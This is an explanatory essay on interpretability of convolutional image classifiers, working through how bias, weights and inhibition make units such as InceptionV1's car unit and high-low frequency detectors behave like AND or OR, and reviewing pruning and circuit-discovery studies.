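# AND-like and OR-like feature composition in vision model circuits

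## How a convolutional unit combines features, and what AND and OR mean for it

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers. The first layer takes three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue values of the pixels, and computes a new set of grids from them. The next layer computes another set from those, and so on. Early grids track simple features such as edges, and some later ones track fur, wheels or eyes. The last layer gives one score per class, such as "Siberian husky".

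A vision model combines simple features, such as edges, into the more complicated ones it uses to recognize a husky, and we can inspect the weights that govern how they combine. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced these weights through one image classifier and reported "cases where the network implements AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features". In logic, AND is true when both inputs are true, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. But the responses inside a network are numbers of any size, not truth values. They are multiplied by positive or negative weights, and each belongs to a particular place in the image. Olah and colleagues do not define the three words for such numbers, so a definition has to come from the arithmetic of a single unit.

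### Layers, units and weights

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes how a convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an input grid. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value under it and adds up the products. If there are several input grids, each has its own kernel, and the layer sums the results. The layer then usually adds a constant, the bias, and applies a non-linear function.

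The resulting output grid belongs to one unit (other names are channel, neuron and filter). A unit therefore has a response at every image position, and the same weights apply at all of them. At any one position the response is

response = ReLU(bias + sum of weight × input)

where the inputs are the responses of earlier units at the positions under the kernel. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone: ReLU(s) = max(0, s).

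A 5x5 kernel holds 25 weights from one earlier unit to one later unit, one for each relative position. The earlier feature raises the later unit's response at positions where the weight is positive and lowers it (inhibition) where the weight is negative. If the weights are positive along the top and negative along the bottom, the same feature excites the unit from above and inhibits it from below. A well-known car unit has roughly this pattern, excited by windows above and wheels below.

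Max pooling is a different operation and has no weights. It slides a window over a grid and keeps the largest number in each patch, so a small shift of the image often leaves the output unchanged. *Wireless Networks Design in the Era of Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as working on each channel separately, which matters for OR.

Olah's group worked mostly on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network as a few ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine modules, labelled 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. Researchers who study the network's internals call these modules mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on, as in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. The grid shrinks from 28 by 28 positions in mixed3a and mixed3b to 14 by 14 in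 mixed4a to mixed4e, while the number of units grows from 256 in mixed3a to 832 in mixed4e.

Each module has four parallel branches. One is a 1x1 convolution, which combines units at a single position. Two others start with a 1x1 convolution that reduces the number of channels (a "bottleneck"), followed by a 3x3 convolution in one branch and a 5x5 convolution in the other. The fourth applies max pooling and then a 1x1 convolution. A ReLU follows every convolution, including the bottlenecks.

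### Two inputs and a bias

Suppose a later unit has two inputs, A for a window and B for a wheel, each with weight 1. Each input is 1 when its part is present at ordinary strength and 0 when the part is absent.

With a bias of −1.5, A alone gives ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0, and so does B alone. Both together give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The unit is AND-like in the sense that it responds only when both parts are present. But if A has strength 2 and B is absent, the response is also 0.5, so a very strong window gives the same response as a window and a wheel. Two windows of strength 1 can also give 0.5 if they appear at different positions under the kernel and both positions have weight 1.

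Changing only the bias, to −0.5, makes the unit OR-like, because either A or B alone is then enough to produce an output of 0.5. Boolean OR would give the same output for both parts as for one, but this unit does not saturate and gives 1.5 for both, three times its output for one.

The weights were identical in the two cases, so a picture of the weights alone can't show whether a unit is AND-like or OR-like. That also depends on the bias and the usual size of the inputs. AND and OR are the two ends of a scale, and nothing in the arithmetic favours the ends over the points between them. For example, suppose a unit has ten inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each with weight 1. With a bias of −9.5, the unit activates only when all ten inputs are on. With −6.5 it needs at least seven, and with −0.5 it needs at least one.

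### The interaction term

One number captures a good deal of how two parts combine:

interaction = response to both − response to A alone − response to B alone + response to neither

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for Boolean AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for Boolean OR, and 0 if the parts simply add.

Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, applied the formula to people weighing several criteria in a decision. They call two criteria complementary when the interaction is positive, since both must be satisfactory, and substitutive when it is negative, since one is enough. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) calls these cases synergy and redundancy. With more than two inputs, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present, and both works take a weighted average over the possible sets of other inputs.

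Applied to the toy unit, with two further biases for comparison, the formula gives this:

| Bias | Neither | One part | Both parts | One part at strength 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The AND-like unit and the OR-like unit both have an interaction of +0.5. Dividing the interaction by the response to both parts together gives 1 for the AND-like unit and one third for the OR-like unit, but a positive value still indicates AND for both. So either part alone can be enough to activate a unit even when its interaction isn't negative.

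The reverse also happens when A has weight 1 and B has weight −1, with no bias. The unit then computes "A and not B", responding only to A alone, and its interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for OR. XOR gives −2. This confusion cannot arise in the setting of Grabisch and colleagues, where satisfying an extra criterion never makes an option worse. Inhibition breaks that condition in a network, and the four separate responses are then more informative than the interaction alone.

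The interaction term also shouldn't be treated as a detector of hidden logic, because the logical formula is partly a choice of notation. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, show that a network's output can be written entirely as a sum of AND effects or entirely as a sum of OR effects. For a pair of inputs, the OR effect is the interaction term with its sign reversed. For example, the AND description of the unit with bias −0.5 adds 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and another 0.5 when both are present. The OR description adds 1 for A and 1 for B, then subtracts 0.5 if at least one is present. Both descriptions reproduce all four responses. Li and Zhang choose among such descriptions by looking for the shortest mixture of AND and OR effects, and *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024)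 lists the ambiguity of this split as an open source of uncertainty in the method.

### Why one ReLU leans towards AND

That the OR-like unit came out above zero is no accident of the numbers chosen. Let s be everything else that reaches the unit, bias included, and let a and c be the amounts that A and B add, neither of them negative. Rearranged, the interaction term is

[ReLU(s + a + c) − ReLU(s + c)] − [ReLU(s + a) − ReLU(s)]

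Each bracket measures what A adds to the response, first with B present and then with B absent. ReLU is convex, since its slope rises from 0 to 1 as the sum passes zero and never decreases. Adding a to a larger sum therefore increases the output by at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. The first bracket is then at least as large as the second, so the interaction is never negative.

*Supermodular Rank* (2023) proves the general version, for any convex function of a weighted sum. The interaction between two inputs is at least 0 if their weights have the same sign and at most 0 if the signs differ. The same-sign case includes two inhibitory inputs. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a mixed3a unit for black-and-white regions whose large weights are almost all negative and come from colour units. They interpret it as roughly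 NOT(one colour OR another OR ...). A single ReLU can compute this exactly. With a bias of 1 and two weights of −1, the response is 1 when neither colour is present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is +1. This is equivalent to an AND over absences, because the unit responds only when every colour is absent.

ReLU leans toward AND because of its shape. *Improving Attribution Methods by Learning Submodular Functions* (2021) describes the opposite case, where non-negative weights and a flattening function such as the square root keep interactions at or below zero. InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, so it has to produce a saturating OR in some other way.

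Extra layers can compute OR if some of their weights are negative. For example, ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1) is Boolean OR, since it gives 0 when both parts are absent and 1 otherwise. A lemma in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) states that a ReLU network with only non-negative weights keeps every pairwise interaction at 0 or above when its inputs are 0 or 1. Such a network cannot compute OR at any depth, because OR has a negative interaction. An induction in *Learning to Solve Bilevel Programs with Binary Tender* (2024) shows why the lemma holds: at each layer, applying an increasing convex function to an increasing function with non-negative interactions keeps those interactions non-negative.

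Max pooling is another way to produce an OR. The larger of A and B is 1 whether one or both are present, so the interaction is −1. But pooling works within one channel, so it gives an OR over positions ("a wheel here or a wheel there") and not directly over different features. For pooling to give an OR over features, an earlier unit must already respond to both. If that unit responds to a window at one position and a wheel at another, pooling over the two positions keeps the larger response instead of adding the two.

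A unit that simply adds two inputs can also behave like OR if the two parts never occur together at the same place, because it never receives the input that would make its response too large. For example, a dog's head cannot face left and right at once, so the sum of a left-facing and a right-facing input behaves like OR on photographs. An artificial image with both could still reveal that the unit is adding them.

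### Naming the units and multiplying out the weights

All this assumes that we know which features A and B are. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers collect the photographs that excite it most. They also use feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step to make the unit respond as strongly as possible. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gives the example of unit 409 in mixed4b. Photographs of dogs excite it, but researchers cannot rule out from photographs alone that it responds only to snouts, or to a fur texture found only on heads. The optimised image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head. In that talk, Olah said that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units and that his group understood about 3,000 of them quite well at the time.

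Feature visualization can fail to distinguish AND from OR, as the toy unit shows. With a bias of −1.5, the best image contains both parts, because one part alone gives no response at ordinary strength. The best image also contains both parts when the bias is −0.5, because two parts give a response of 1.5 and one gives only 0.5. An image of a whole dog's head is therefore compatible with a unit that needs every part and with one that responds to any of them. Olah and colleagues compare these images to variable names in a program, and do not claim that one captures all of a unit's behaviour.

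A feature can be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several units in a layer, rather than a single unit, and some units respond to several unrelated things. Gorton (2024) re-examined the early layers of InceptionV1 using sparse autoencoders, which extract such directions. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, did the same for mixed4a to mixed4e and found examples of related features gathering in one branch, such as the 5x5 branch. The arithmetic of bias and interaction applies to any inputs, but if the named unit is only part of the feature, an experiment on that unit tests only that part of the feature.

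In the 5x5 branch of mixed4c, the 512 units of mixed4b first pass through a bottleneck, a 1x1 convolution with only 24 channels. These channels are hard to name because each mixes many features. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) instead uses expanded weights, which link units on either side of the bottleneck directly. To find the expanded weight between two units at one position in the 5x5 grid, multiply the earlier unit's weight into each bottleneck channel by that channel's weight into the later unit at that position, then add the 24 products. Repeating this for every position gives a 5x5 grid of weights between two units with recognisable features. Most published pictures of circuits in these branches show expanded weights.

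The shortcut leaves out the ReLU after the bottleneck. This does no harm while the bottleneck channels stay above zero, but when they switch on and off, the expanded weights can hide how the unit combines its features. Suppose one channel computes ReLU(A − B), another computes ReLU(B − A), and the later unit adds the two. The unit responds to A alone and to B alone but not to both together, which is XOR. Yet its expanded weights from A and B are both 1 − 1 = 0, as if it ignored them. Voss and colleagues report a cancellation of this sort in units for object boundaries when they expand the weights across two full layers.

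The missing ReLU also limits the convexity argument, which holds for one ReLU over its immediate inputs. The path from mixed4b to a 5x5 unit of mixed4c has two ReLUs and weights of both signs, so positive expanded weights from windows and wheels do not guarantee that the interaction between the two features is non-negative. Determining its sign requires measuring the unit's responses.

### Four questions for any unit

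Four questions cover most of what it could mean to say that a particular unit computes AND or OR. Each has its own experiment, which involves either editing images or setting the earlier units' responses directly.

1. Is each part necessary? Remove one part and keep the rest. The toy unit with bias −1.5 drops from 0.5 to 0, while the one with bias −0.5 drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and still responds.

2. Is one part sufficient? Present it alone. With more than two parts this is not just the first question turned round. In the unit that demands any seven of ten inputs, no part is necessary and none is sufficient, and neither AND nor OR describes it.

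3. Does position matter? Keep all the parts and move them, for instance by putting the wheels above the windows. A Boolean input has no location, but a 5x5 kernel can assign the same feature a positive weight at one position and a negative weight at another.

4. Does strength matter? Make one part stronger, or repeat it under the kernel, and leave the other out. If the response returns, the unit was adding up evidence to a threshold, and the missing part was required only at the strengths first tried.

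## A car unit built from windows, wheels and car bodies

Unit 447 of mixed4c responds to cars and is probably the best-known example of an object detector assembled from parts. Olah and colleagues traced its inputs through the weights from the previous layer. Windows excite the unit from the top of its 5x5 kernel and wheels excite it from the bottom, matching their positions on a car. In the next layer, the network has no dedicated car unit and spreads the car feature over units that respond mostly to dogs.

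*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists units 237, 373 and 491 of mixed4b as the inputs with the largest weights to the car unit. Together they respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Each connects to the car unit through a 5x5 grid of expanded weights, so the usual picture of the circuit contains 3 × 25 = 75 numbers. Mixed4b has 512 units, which gives 512 × 25 = 12,800 expanded weights into the car unit, so the picture shows about 0.6% of them.

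### Four questions for the car unit

It is tempting to read the picture as "windows AND wheels AND car body". But the bias matters too, as it did with two inputs. Take a simplified car unit with three inputs, each with weight 1 and equal to 1 when its part is present. Three different biases give three different units:

| Bias | One part | Two parts | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
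| −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three units respond to a complete car, but the unit with bias −0.5 also responds to a wheel alone, the one with bias −1.5 needs at least two parts, and the one with bias −2.5 needs all of them. The real unit could be any of these, or something in between.

The positive weights show that windows and wheels both raise the response of unit 447, but not that the response disappears when one is missing. Photographs of cars whose wheels are hidden, for example by a hedge, or edited out could help test this. Nobody seems to have published the unit's response to such images.

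No test of wheels alone or windows alone appears to have been published either, so it is also unknown whether one part is enough to activate the car unit. The answer depends on the unit's bias, how strongly the wheel unit responds to an ordinary wheel, and the activity of the other 509 units of mixed4b. Those other units matter because a photograph of a single wheel also contains a road, a wall or a bicycle frame, any of which may excite or inhibit the car unit.

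The weights are most informative about position. A unit with these weights should respond more strongly to an upright car than to one on its roof. The size of this difference depends on the rest of each grid, for instance on whether a window in the bottom rows inhibits the unit or has no effect.

A clean way to test this would be to record the responses of mixed4b to an upright car, flip those grids top to bottom, and compute mixed4c from the flipped grids. A photograph of an upside-down car would be a worse test. A wheel looks much the same either way up, but the window unit may respond less to an inverted window, and the car unit would then lose an input for a reason unrelated to its own weights. Neither experiment seems to have been published for this unit.

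A stack of tyres puts many wheels under the kernel at once. If the unit simply adds its inputs, enough tyres might push it past its threshold even with no window present. This is possible given the weights, but only measurement would show how strongly the unit responds. The prediction is also uncertain because expanded weights leave out the ReLU in the bottleneck between the layers.

Olah and colleagues expect someone who understands a circuit not only to read its weights but also to predict what happens when they change. For dogs, Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. A comparable edit to the car unit would at least show whether the removed component is necessary.

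### An automated search that finds the same inputs

Rajaram and colleagues, who wanted to find circuits without reading weights by hand, later came closest to a test. Their method, cross-layer attribution, scores each pair of units in neighbouring layers on a set of example images. The score is the earlier unit's response multiplied by a gradient, which measures how much the later unit's response would change if the earlier one changed slightly. A unit that does not respond to cars therefore gets a low score on car images, even if its weight is large. The algorithm averages the scores over the images and picks a fixed number of units per layer. It then goes back and forth through the layers, reselecting the units with the strongest links to those already chosen, until the selection stops changing.

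Rajaram and colleagues ran their search method on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, keeping five units in each of mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The search recovered unit 447 and all three of its known inputs. It also found two other units in mixed4b and four in mixed4c, which they describe as selective for car features too.

This is decent evidence that the original three inputs matter on real photographs and are not an accident of sorting by weight. It also makes the car unit look less special, since at least four others in the same layer respond to cars. It is hard to tell how many more there are because the method returns exactly as many units per layer as the user asks for, which Rajaram and colleagues name as its main limitation.

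They also tested whether the circuit affects the network's output. They replaced the responses along each path with responses to a picture of a banana and measured how far the predictions for sports cars shifted. The shift was larger than for circuits chosen by weight size, by attribution to the car classes, or at random. But because the experiment disrupts the whole circuit and measures the final prediction, it gives no separate result for a car without its windows or for unit 447 itself.

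A second experiment by the same group bears more directly on AND. They built a dataset, CatFish, in which each image shows two objects side by side on a plain background, and each class is a pair such as "tabby-pajama". Choosing the right class requires an AND of both objects, because a tabby cat alone fits several classes. They retrained InceptionV1 on 20 classes made from 10 kinds of object, then looked for the circuit behind each kind and cut the connections between that circuit's first two layers.

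When the network was given pictures of a sports car and a loafer (the shoe) with its sports-car circuit cut, it spread its prediction roughly equally over all the classes that contain a loafer. So the network had learned the two objects as separate pieces of evidence, and removing one left the other usable. This doesn't show that the class unit for "sportscar-loafer" is AND-like. Predicted probabilities must add up to 1, so the loafer classes get equal probabilities whether they all keep high scores or all drop to the same low score.

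CatFish also shows a risk in relying on diagrams based on weights. Cutting the units with the largest weights had a negligible effect on accuracy, similar to cutting random units, while cutting the units found by attribution had a large effect. This result comes from the last three layers of a retrained network. The two ways of choosing inputs agree for the car unit, but they may not agree elsewhere.

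### Three inputs and the connections left out

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, use the car diagram to raise a more general objection. Drawing only three inputs implicitly ignores every other connection into the unit. They ask what justifies that choice and how much of the unit's behaviour the simplified circuit preserves. They add that the diagram does not explain how the network builds a wheel detector, so it only moves the problem back one layer.

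The objection seems right to me as far as the published diagram goes.

Many small weights can add up to more than three large ones, and we can't rule that out by looking only at a picture of the large ones. Hamblin and colleagues address this by deleting whole kernels, each of which links one channel to one channel of the next layer, and measuring what remains.

1. Choose a target unit and 2,000 random ImageNet photographs, two from each class.

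2. Score every kernel that can influence the target, all the way back to the pixels. For each photograph, multiply the kernel's output at each position by the gradient of the target's response with respect to that output. Take the absolute value and average over positions. The result, the saliency score, estimates how much the target would change if that kernel's output were zero.

3. Add up each kernel's scores over the photographs and rank the kernels.

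4. Keep a chosen fraction from the top of the ranking and set the other kernels to zero. There is no retraining, so whatever still works was already in the network.

5. Run the same photographs through the pruned network and correlate the target's responses with its original ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of responses rise and fall in exact proportion.

Step 2 uses the gradient because a large weight can have little effect on the target. For example, a kernel with large weights may feed a channel that reaches the target only through a tiny weight in a later layer. Ranking by weight size would keep this kernel, but the tiny weight makes its gradient small, so it gets a low score. Hamblin and colleagues found that this score and two other gradient-based scores performed about equally well, and that all three beat ranking by weight size in every network they tried: AlexNet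 (an earlier and simpler ImageNet classifier), VGG11, Inception, ResNet18, and a version of AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero.

For that comparison, they took 60 random units per network and pruned each to 13 levels, from 99% of the relevant kernels down to 0.1%. They then pruned all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version trained with the penalty, every unit kept a correlation above 0.99 with its original responses after losing half its kernels. The units began to differ widely when about a fifth of the kernels or fewer remained. Some deteriorated quickly, while others still followed their original responses closely with only 0.1% of the kernels.

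Hamblin and colleagues highlight unit 56 of AlexNet's third convolutional layer, conv3:56. The full circuit leading to this unit has 12,864 kernels, but a circuit of 13 still produces highly correlated responses and is small enough to show in full in one diagram. By following the thickest connections in the diagram, they conclude that the unit mainly detects a magenta dot in the middle right of its field of view.

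So a small diagram can be a fair summary of a unit, but the 896 units vary enough that each diagram has to be tested separately. The three named inputs reach the car unit through the 24 bottleneck channels, so the test would keep the 3 × 24 small kernels that lead from those inputs into the bottleneck and the 24 that lead on to the car unit, and delete the other kernels into the bottleneck. A high correlation would answer the objection. Hamblin and colleagues' worked examples are all AlexNet units, and the correlation for the three-input car circuit seems never to have been published.

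Even a correlation of 1 would not show whether a unit is AND-like or OR-like. If every photograph shows either a whole car or no car, the simplified car unit with bias −0.5 responds with 2.5 or 0, and the one with bias −2.5 responds with 0.5 or 0. Their responses are perfectly correlated, although the first unit responds to a wheel alone and the second responds only when all three parts are present. Distinguishing them requires photographs that show only some of the parts, and few random ImageNet photographs show any car, whole or partial.

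### How far to trust the words "window" and "wheel"

This account assumes that the input units detect windows, wheels and car bodies, as their names suggest. Those names are based largely on feature visualizations and on the photographs that activate each unit most, and both can mislead.

The magenta-dot unit comes from an ordinary network. As Hamblin and colleagues point out, its feature visualization looks complicated enough to suggest a far more complex function. If their 13 kernels capture most of what the unit does, much of the detail in the visualization matters little to its function. The optimisation adds anything that raises the unit's response, even slightly, and the finished image doesn't show which parts mattered.

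Deliberate manipulation can cause more drastic failures. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, describe earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues (2023), who modified a network so that its feature visualizations became misleading while its responses to natural images stayed the same. Nanfack and colleagues changed the visualizations and the top photographs together. In two layers of AlexNet, most units ended up with the same few images in both, so a reader could learn nothing about any of these units from them.

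Yet the behaviour of units in the last convolutional layer had changed little. Nanfack and colleagues compared each unit's ranking of photographs before and after the manipulation and found the two rankings fairly similar, with only the photographs at the very top replaced. Circuits found by pruning changed less under this manipulation than they had expected, so they designed a second one, which changed both the top photographs and the circuits.

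These results show that the images that activate a unit most strongly can misrepresent its general behaviour. They do not show how often this happens in ordinarily trained networks that nobody has manipulated, such as the one containing the car circuit. Examining images that activate a unit less strongly gives a fuller picture of it. For example, a "wheel" unit is better documented if we know that it responds strongly to wheels, moderately to steering wheels and plates, and hardly at all to windows than if we know only the nine photographs that activate it most.

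Olah and colleagues anticipated part of this worry and argued that the methods fail in different ways. A feature visualization establishes what causes the unit to respond, since the optimisation put everything in the image there to raise the response. Photographs show what the unit responds to in practice, and may reveal a second, unrelated kind of image. As a further check, the weights show which earlier features build the unit and which later units use it.

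The car unit's weights support the names "window" and "wheel". The names came from images, but the weights place the feature called "window" above the feature called "wheel", as in a real car. This agreement would be a strange coincidence if the names had nothing to do with the features. It does not show that the names are exactly right, because a detector for dark glossy panels, or for the line where a roof meets the sky, would also belong at the top of a car. Ruling out these alternatives would require synthetic images, such as renderings of a 3D car model with its windows made opaque or removed. Olah and colleagues suggest using 3D models to test dog-head detectors from different angles, and say that such tests take a lot of effort for high-level features.

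A unit's name may also be accurate but incomplete. Bozoukov writes that superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, seems to be prevalent in mixed4a to mixed4e, a range that includes both ends of the car circuit. The wheel unit may carry features besides wheels, and other units may carry part of the wheel feature. Silencing the wheel unit would then remove those extra features and leave part of the wheel feature in place, so the change in the car unit's response would be hard to interpret as the effect of wheels.

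### Automatic discovery and stability

More recent methods look for groups of units rather than a single unit with a clear label. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from the units that respond unusually strongly to a given image and work forwards. To test whether one unit feeds another, they set the earlier unit to zero and measure how far the later one drops. They keep the connection if the drop is large and the two units also share many of the images that activate them most strongly. In ResNet50, they found a "wheel" circuit shared across pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, so wheels seem to serve as a common part in at least one other network.

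In a test on 100 images, silencing the circuits for each image reduced ResNet50's average output score from 17.17 to 6.41. Silencing the same number of units outside the circuits reduced it only to 16.12, and silencing random units reduced it to 15.66, so the circuits contain units that matter to the score.

Kwon and colleagues also silence single units, which helps show how features combine because it is close to an automatic test of necessity. If silencing a unit makes a later unit's response rise, they count the effect as zero, so inhibition never appears in the circuit. A car unit suppressed by wheels in the wrong place would therefore look the same as one unaffected by them. The test can also miss an OR. If either of two inputs is enough and the response saturates, silencing one changes nothing as long as the other is active, so both appear irrelevant. Silencing inputs in pairs would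 reveal the OR, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, so Kwon and colleagues silence one at a time.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certified Circuits* that a second search would often find a different circuit, because swapping a few example images for equally good ones can change which units a method selects. To address this, they delete each example image with a probability of 60%, run the discovery method on the remaining images, and repeat this 1,000 times. A unit enters the circuit only if it is selected in nearly all the runs (the threshold is 95%, with an allowance for sampling error). At these settings, they can prove with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one image would leave those decisions unchanged. Other settings allow for more changes.

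In ResNet-101 the resulting circuits kept 34% of the channels and classified 95% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits that kept 70% of the channels and 78% for the complete network. The circuits can score higher than the complete network because Anani and colleagues test each one only on images of its own class, so removing the evidence for other classes can raise its score. For example, a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile class. The accuracy figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the circuits compute what the network computes.

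Anani and colleagues tested stability more directly by repeating the search on different collections of images, such as unusual or corrupted photographs. They measured the overlap between old and new circuits by IoU, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The voted circuits generally overlapped more, though on one of the four collections, circuits found with and without the vote both varied a great deal. For the class "digital watch", the units the vote kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those it removed responded to hands and wrists.

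Roads and parking spaces could have the same role in a search for car circuits as wrists. Rajaram and colleagues tested one form of stability by asking for slightly larger circuits, and found an IoU of at least 0.85 between one size and the next. Repeating the search with a different 100 cars would show whether the two extra inputs from mixed4b are as dependable as the windows, wheels and car bodies, which two separate methods have found.

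## Units for fine texture beside smooth texture, and the boundary units they feed

Simpler units, nearer the input, are a better place to study how parts combine because their test images are easier to make. Drawing two patches of texture side by side takes less work than producing an image of a car without its windows.

Fine and smooth textures differ in spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes from place to place. Fur and gravel have high spatial frequency, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus wall has low spatial frequency. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, describe fifteen units of mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. They found the units unexpectedly while cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1. The units may help find the edges of objects, since a camera focused on a bird often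 blurs the trees behind it.

### Optimised images, photographs and drawn textures

In the feature visualizations, all of these units show fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. A single optimised image could miss a second, unrelated pattern that also excites the unit, so Schubert and colleagues optimised batches of images with an extra term that rewards differences within each batch. The images varied, but all of them kept the contrast between fine and smooth texture. This is good evidence against a second pattern that excites the units strongly. It is weaker evidence about whether fine texture alone produces a weak response, because the optimisation would keep adding smooth texture beside it.

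The photographs that most strongly activate unit 136 include a microphone's metal lattice, a hummingbird's head feathers and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, often against a blurred background. The unit also responds to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, which is not the edge of an object. So the unit responds to a change of texture, which often but not always coincides with an object's boundary.

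Schubert and colleagues then drew their own images, each with one finely patterned half and one coarsely patterned half. They rotated the pattern through a full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded only within a limited range of orientations, and the ranges together covered all 360 degrees. The full rotation was needed to distinguish units for fine texture on the left from units for fine texture on the right, because both respond to a vertical dividing line but to patterns rotated 180 degrees from each other.

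These images are a good test of position, which nobody seems to have tested for the car unit. They are weaker evidence about whether the units need both textures. The article uses them to draw a conclusion about orientation and does not discuss how the units respond when both sides have the same texture.

### Two factors shared by the detectors

The orientation could already be present in conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a, if conv2d2 contains units that detect oriented changes in texture and mixed3a only refines them. Alternatively, conv2d2 might contain only units for fine texture and units for smooth texture, with no preferred direction, and the orientation would come from the positions at which each kind excites the mixed3a unit.

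The weights support the explanation based on position. Most of the conv2d2 units with large weights into unit 110 of mixed3a fall into two groups. One group excites unit 110 from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. Schubert and colleagues found that the same two groups feed all the high-low frequency detectors, and that only the spatial pattern of the weights differs between detectors.

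To check the grouping, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simple patterns. For one detector, the approximation is

weight(position, earlier unit) ≈ H(position) × h(earlier unit) + L(position) × l(earlier unit)

The lists h and l give how much each conv2d2 unit contributes to the two factors. Their entries are non-negative, and all the detectors use the same lists. Each detector has its own grids H and L, whose entries can be positive or negative. The factorisation is called "one-sided" because only the lists have to be non-negative. These weights run through a bottleneck and a 3x3 convolution, so H and L have nine entries each, and 18 numbers describe how a detector arranges the two factors in space.

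The list h represents fine texture and l represents smooth texture. Schubert and colleagues call them the HF-factor and the LF-factor. Several conv2d2 units contribute substantially to each factor, with the five largest shares ranging from 0.93 to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor. In the grids, the HF-factor excites the detector on the side where fine texture should appear and inhibits it on the other side, while the LF-factor shows nearly the opposite pattern.

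The evidence for the split into an HF-factor and an LF-factor is that the same two lists fit several detectors and that the factors pass a separate test. Getting two factors is not evidence in itself, because a factorisation into two parts always returns two. For the test, the researchers drew images with a single region of texture and varied its frequency and rotation. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, and rotation made little difference to either.

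The network's architecture may make the result look stronger than it is, because the 1x1 bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a already forces the weights through a small number of channels, which is much like factorising them. Schubert and colleagues raise this concern and respond that similar factors appear in networks without the bottleneck.

They also describe a unit that fits less neatly, unit 181 of conv2d2, which responds to a contrast between textures and so already has a spatial layout. If detector 70 of mixed3a used that layout, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, unit 181 contributes much like any other member of the HF-factor, perhaps with a slight positive weight overall. Oddly, the HF-factor also responds a little to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours fill the fine side of the visualizations.

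Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show the weight grids of several detectors together. The same pattern appears rotated from one grid to the next, so understanding one detector provides much of what is needed to understand all fifteen. They warn that such families may not be exact, since one member can be wired slightly differently or have a small exception.

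### An AND, or a sum with signs?

Each of these detectors computes a weighted sum in which each factor adds to the total on one side and subtracts from it on the other. One of them could naturally be described as "fine on the left AND smooth on the right", and on some images that description gives the same result as the sum.

Take a simplified detector for fine texture on the left. Fine texture adds 1 on the left and subtracts 1 on the right. Smooth texture adds 1 on the right and subtracts 1 on the left. If each side is either fine or smooth, there are four possible images. With no bias, the sums are 2 for fine then smooth, 0 for fine on both sides, 0 for smooth on both sides, and −2 for smooth then fine. After the ReLU, with two other biases for comparison, the responses are:

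| Left side | Right side | Bias −1 | Bias 0 | Bias +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | smooth | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| fine | fine | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| smooth | smooth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| smooth | fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of 0 or −1, the detector responds to only one of the four images, so it is AND-like. Inhibition makes it AND-like even without a negative bias. Replacing the smooth right side with fine texture removes a contribution of +1 and adds one of −1, which cancels the left side's positive contribution. With a bias of +1, the detector also responds to uniform textures, a third as strongly as to the full pattern. The article does not report the real units' biases.

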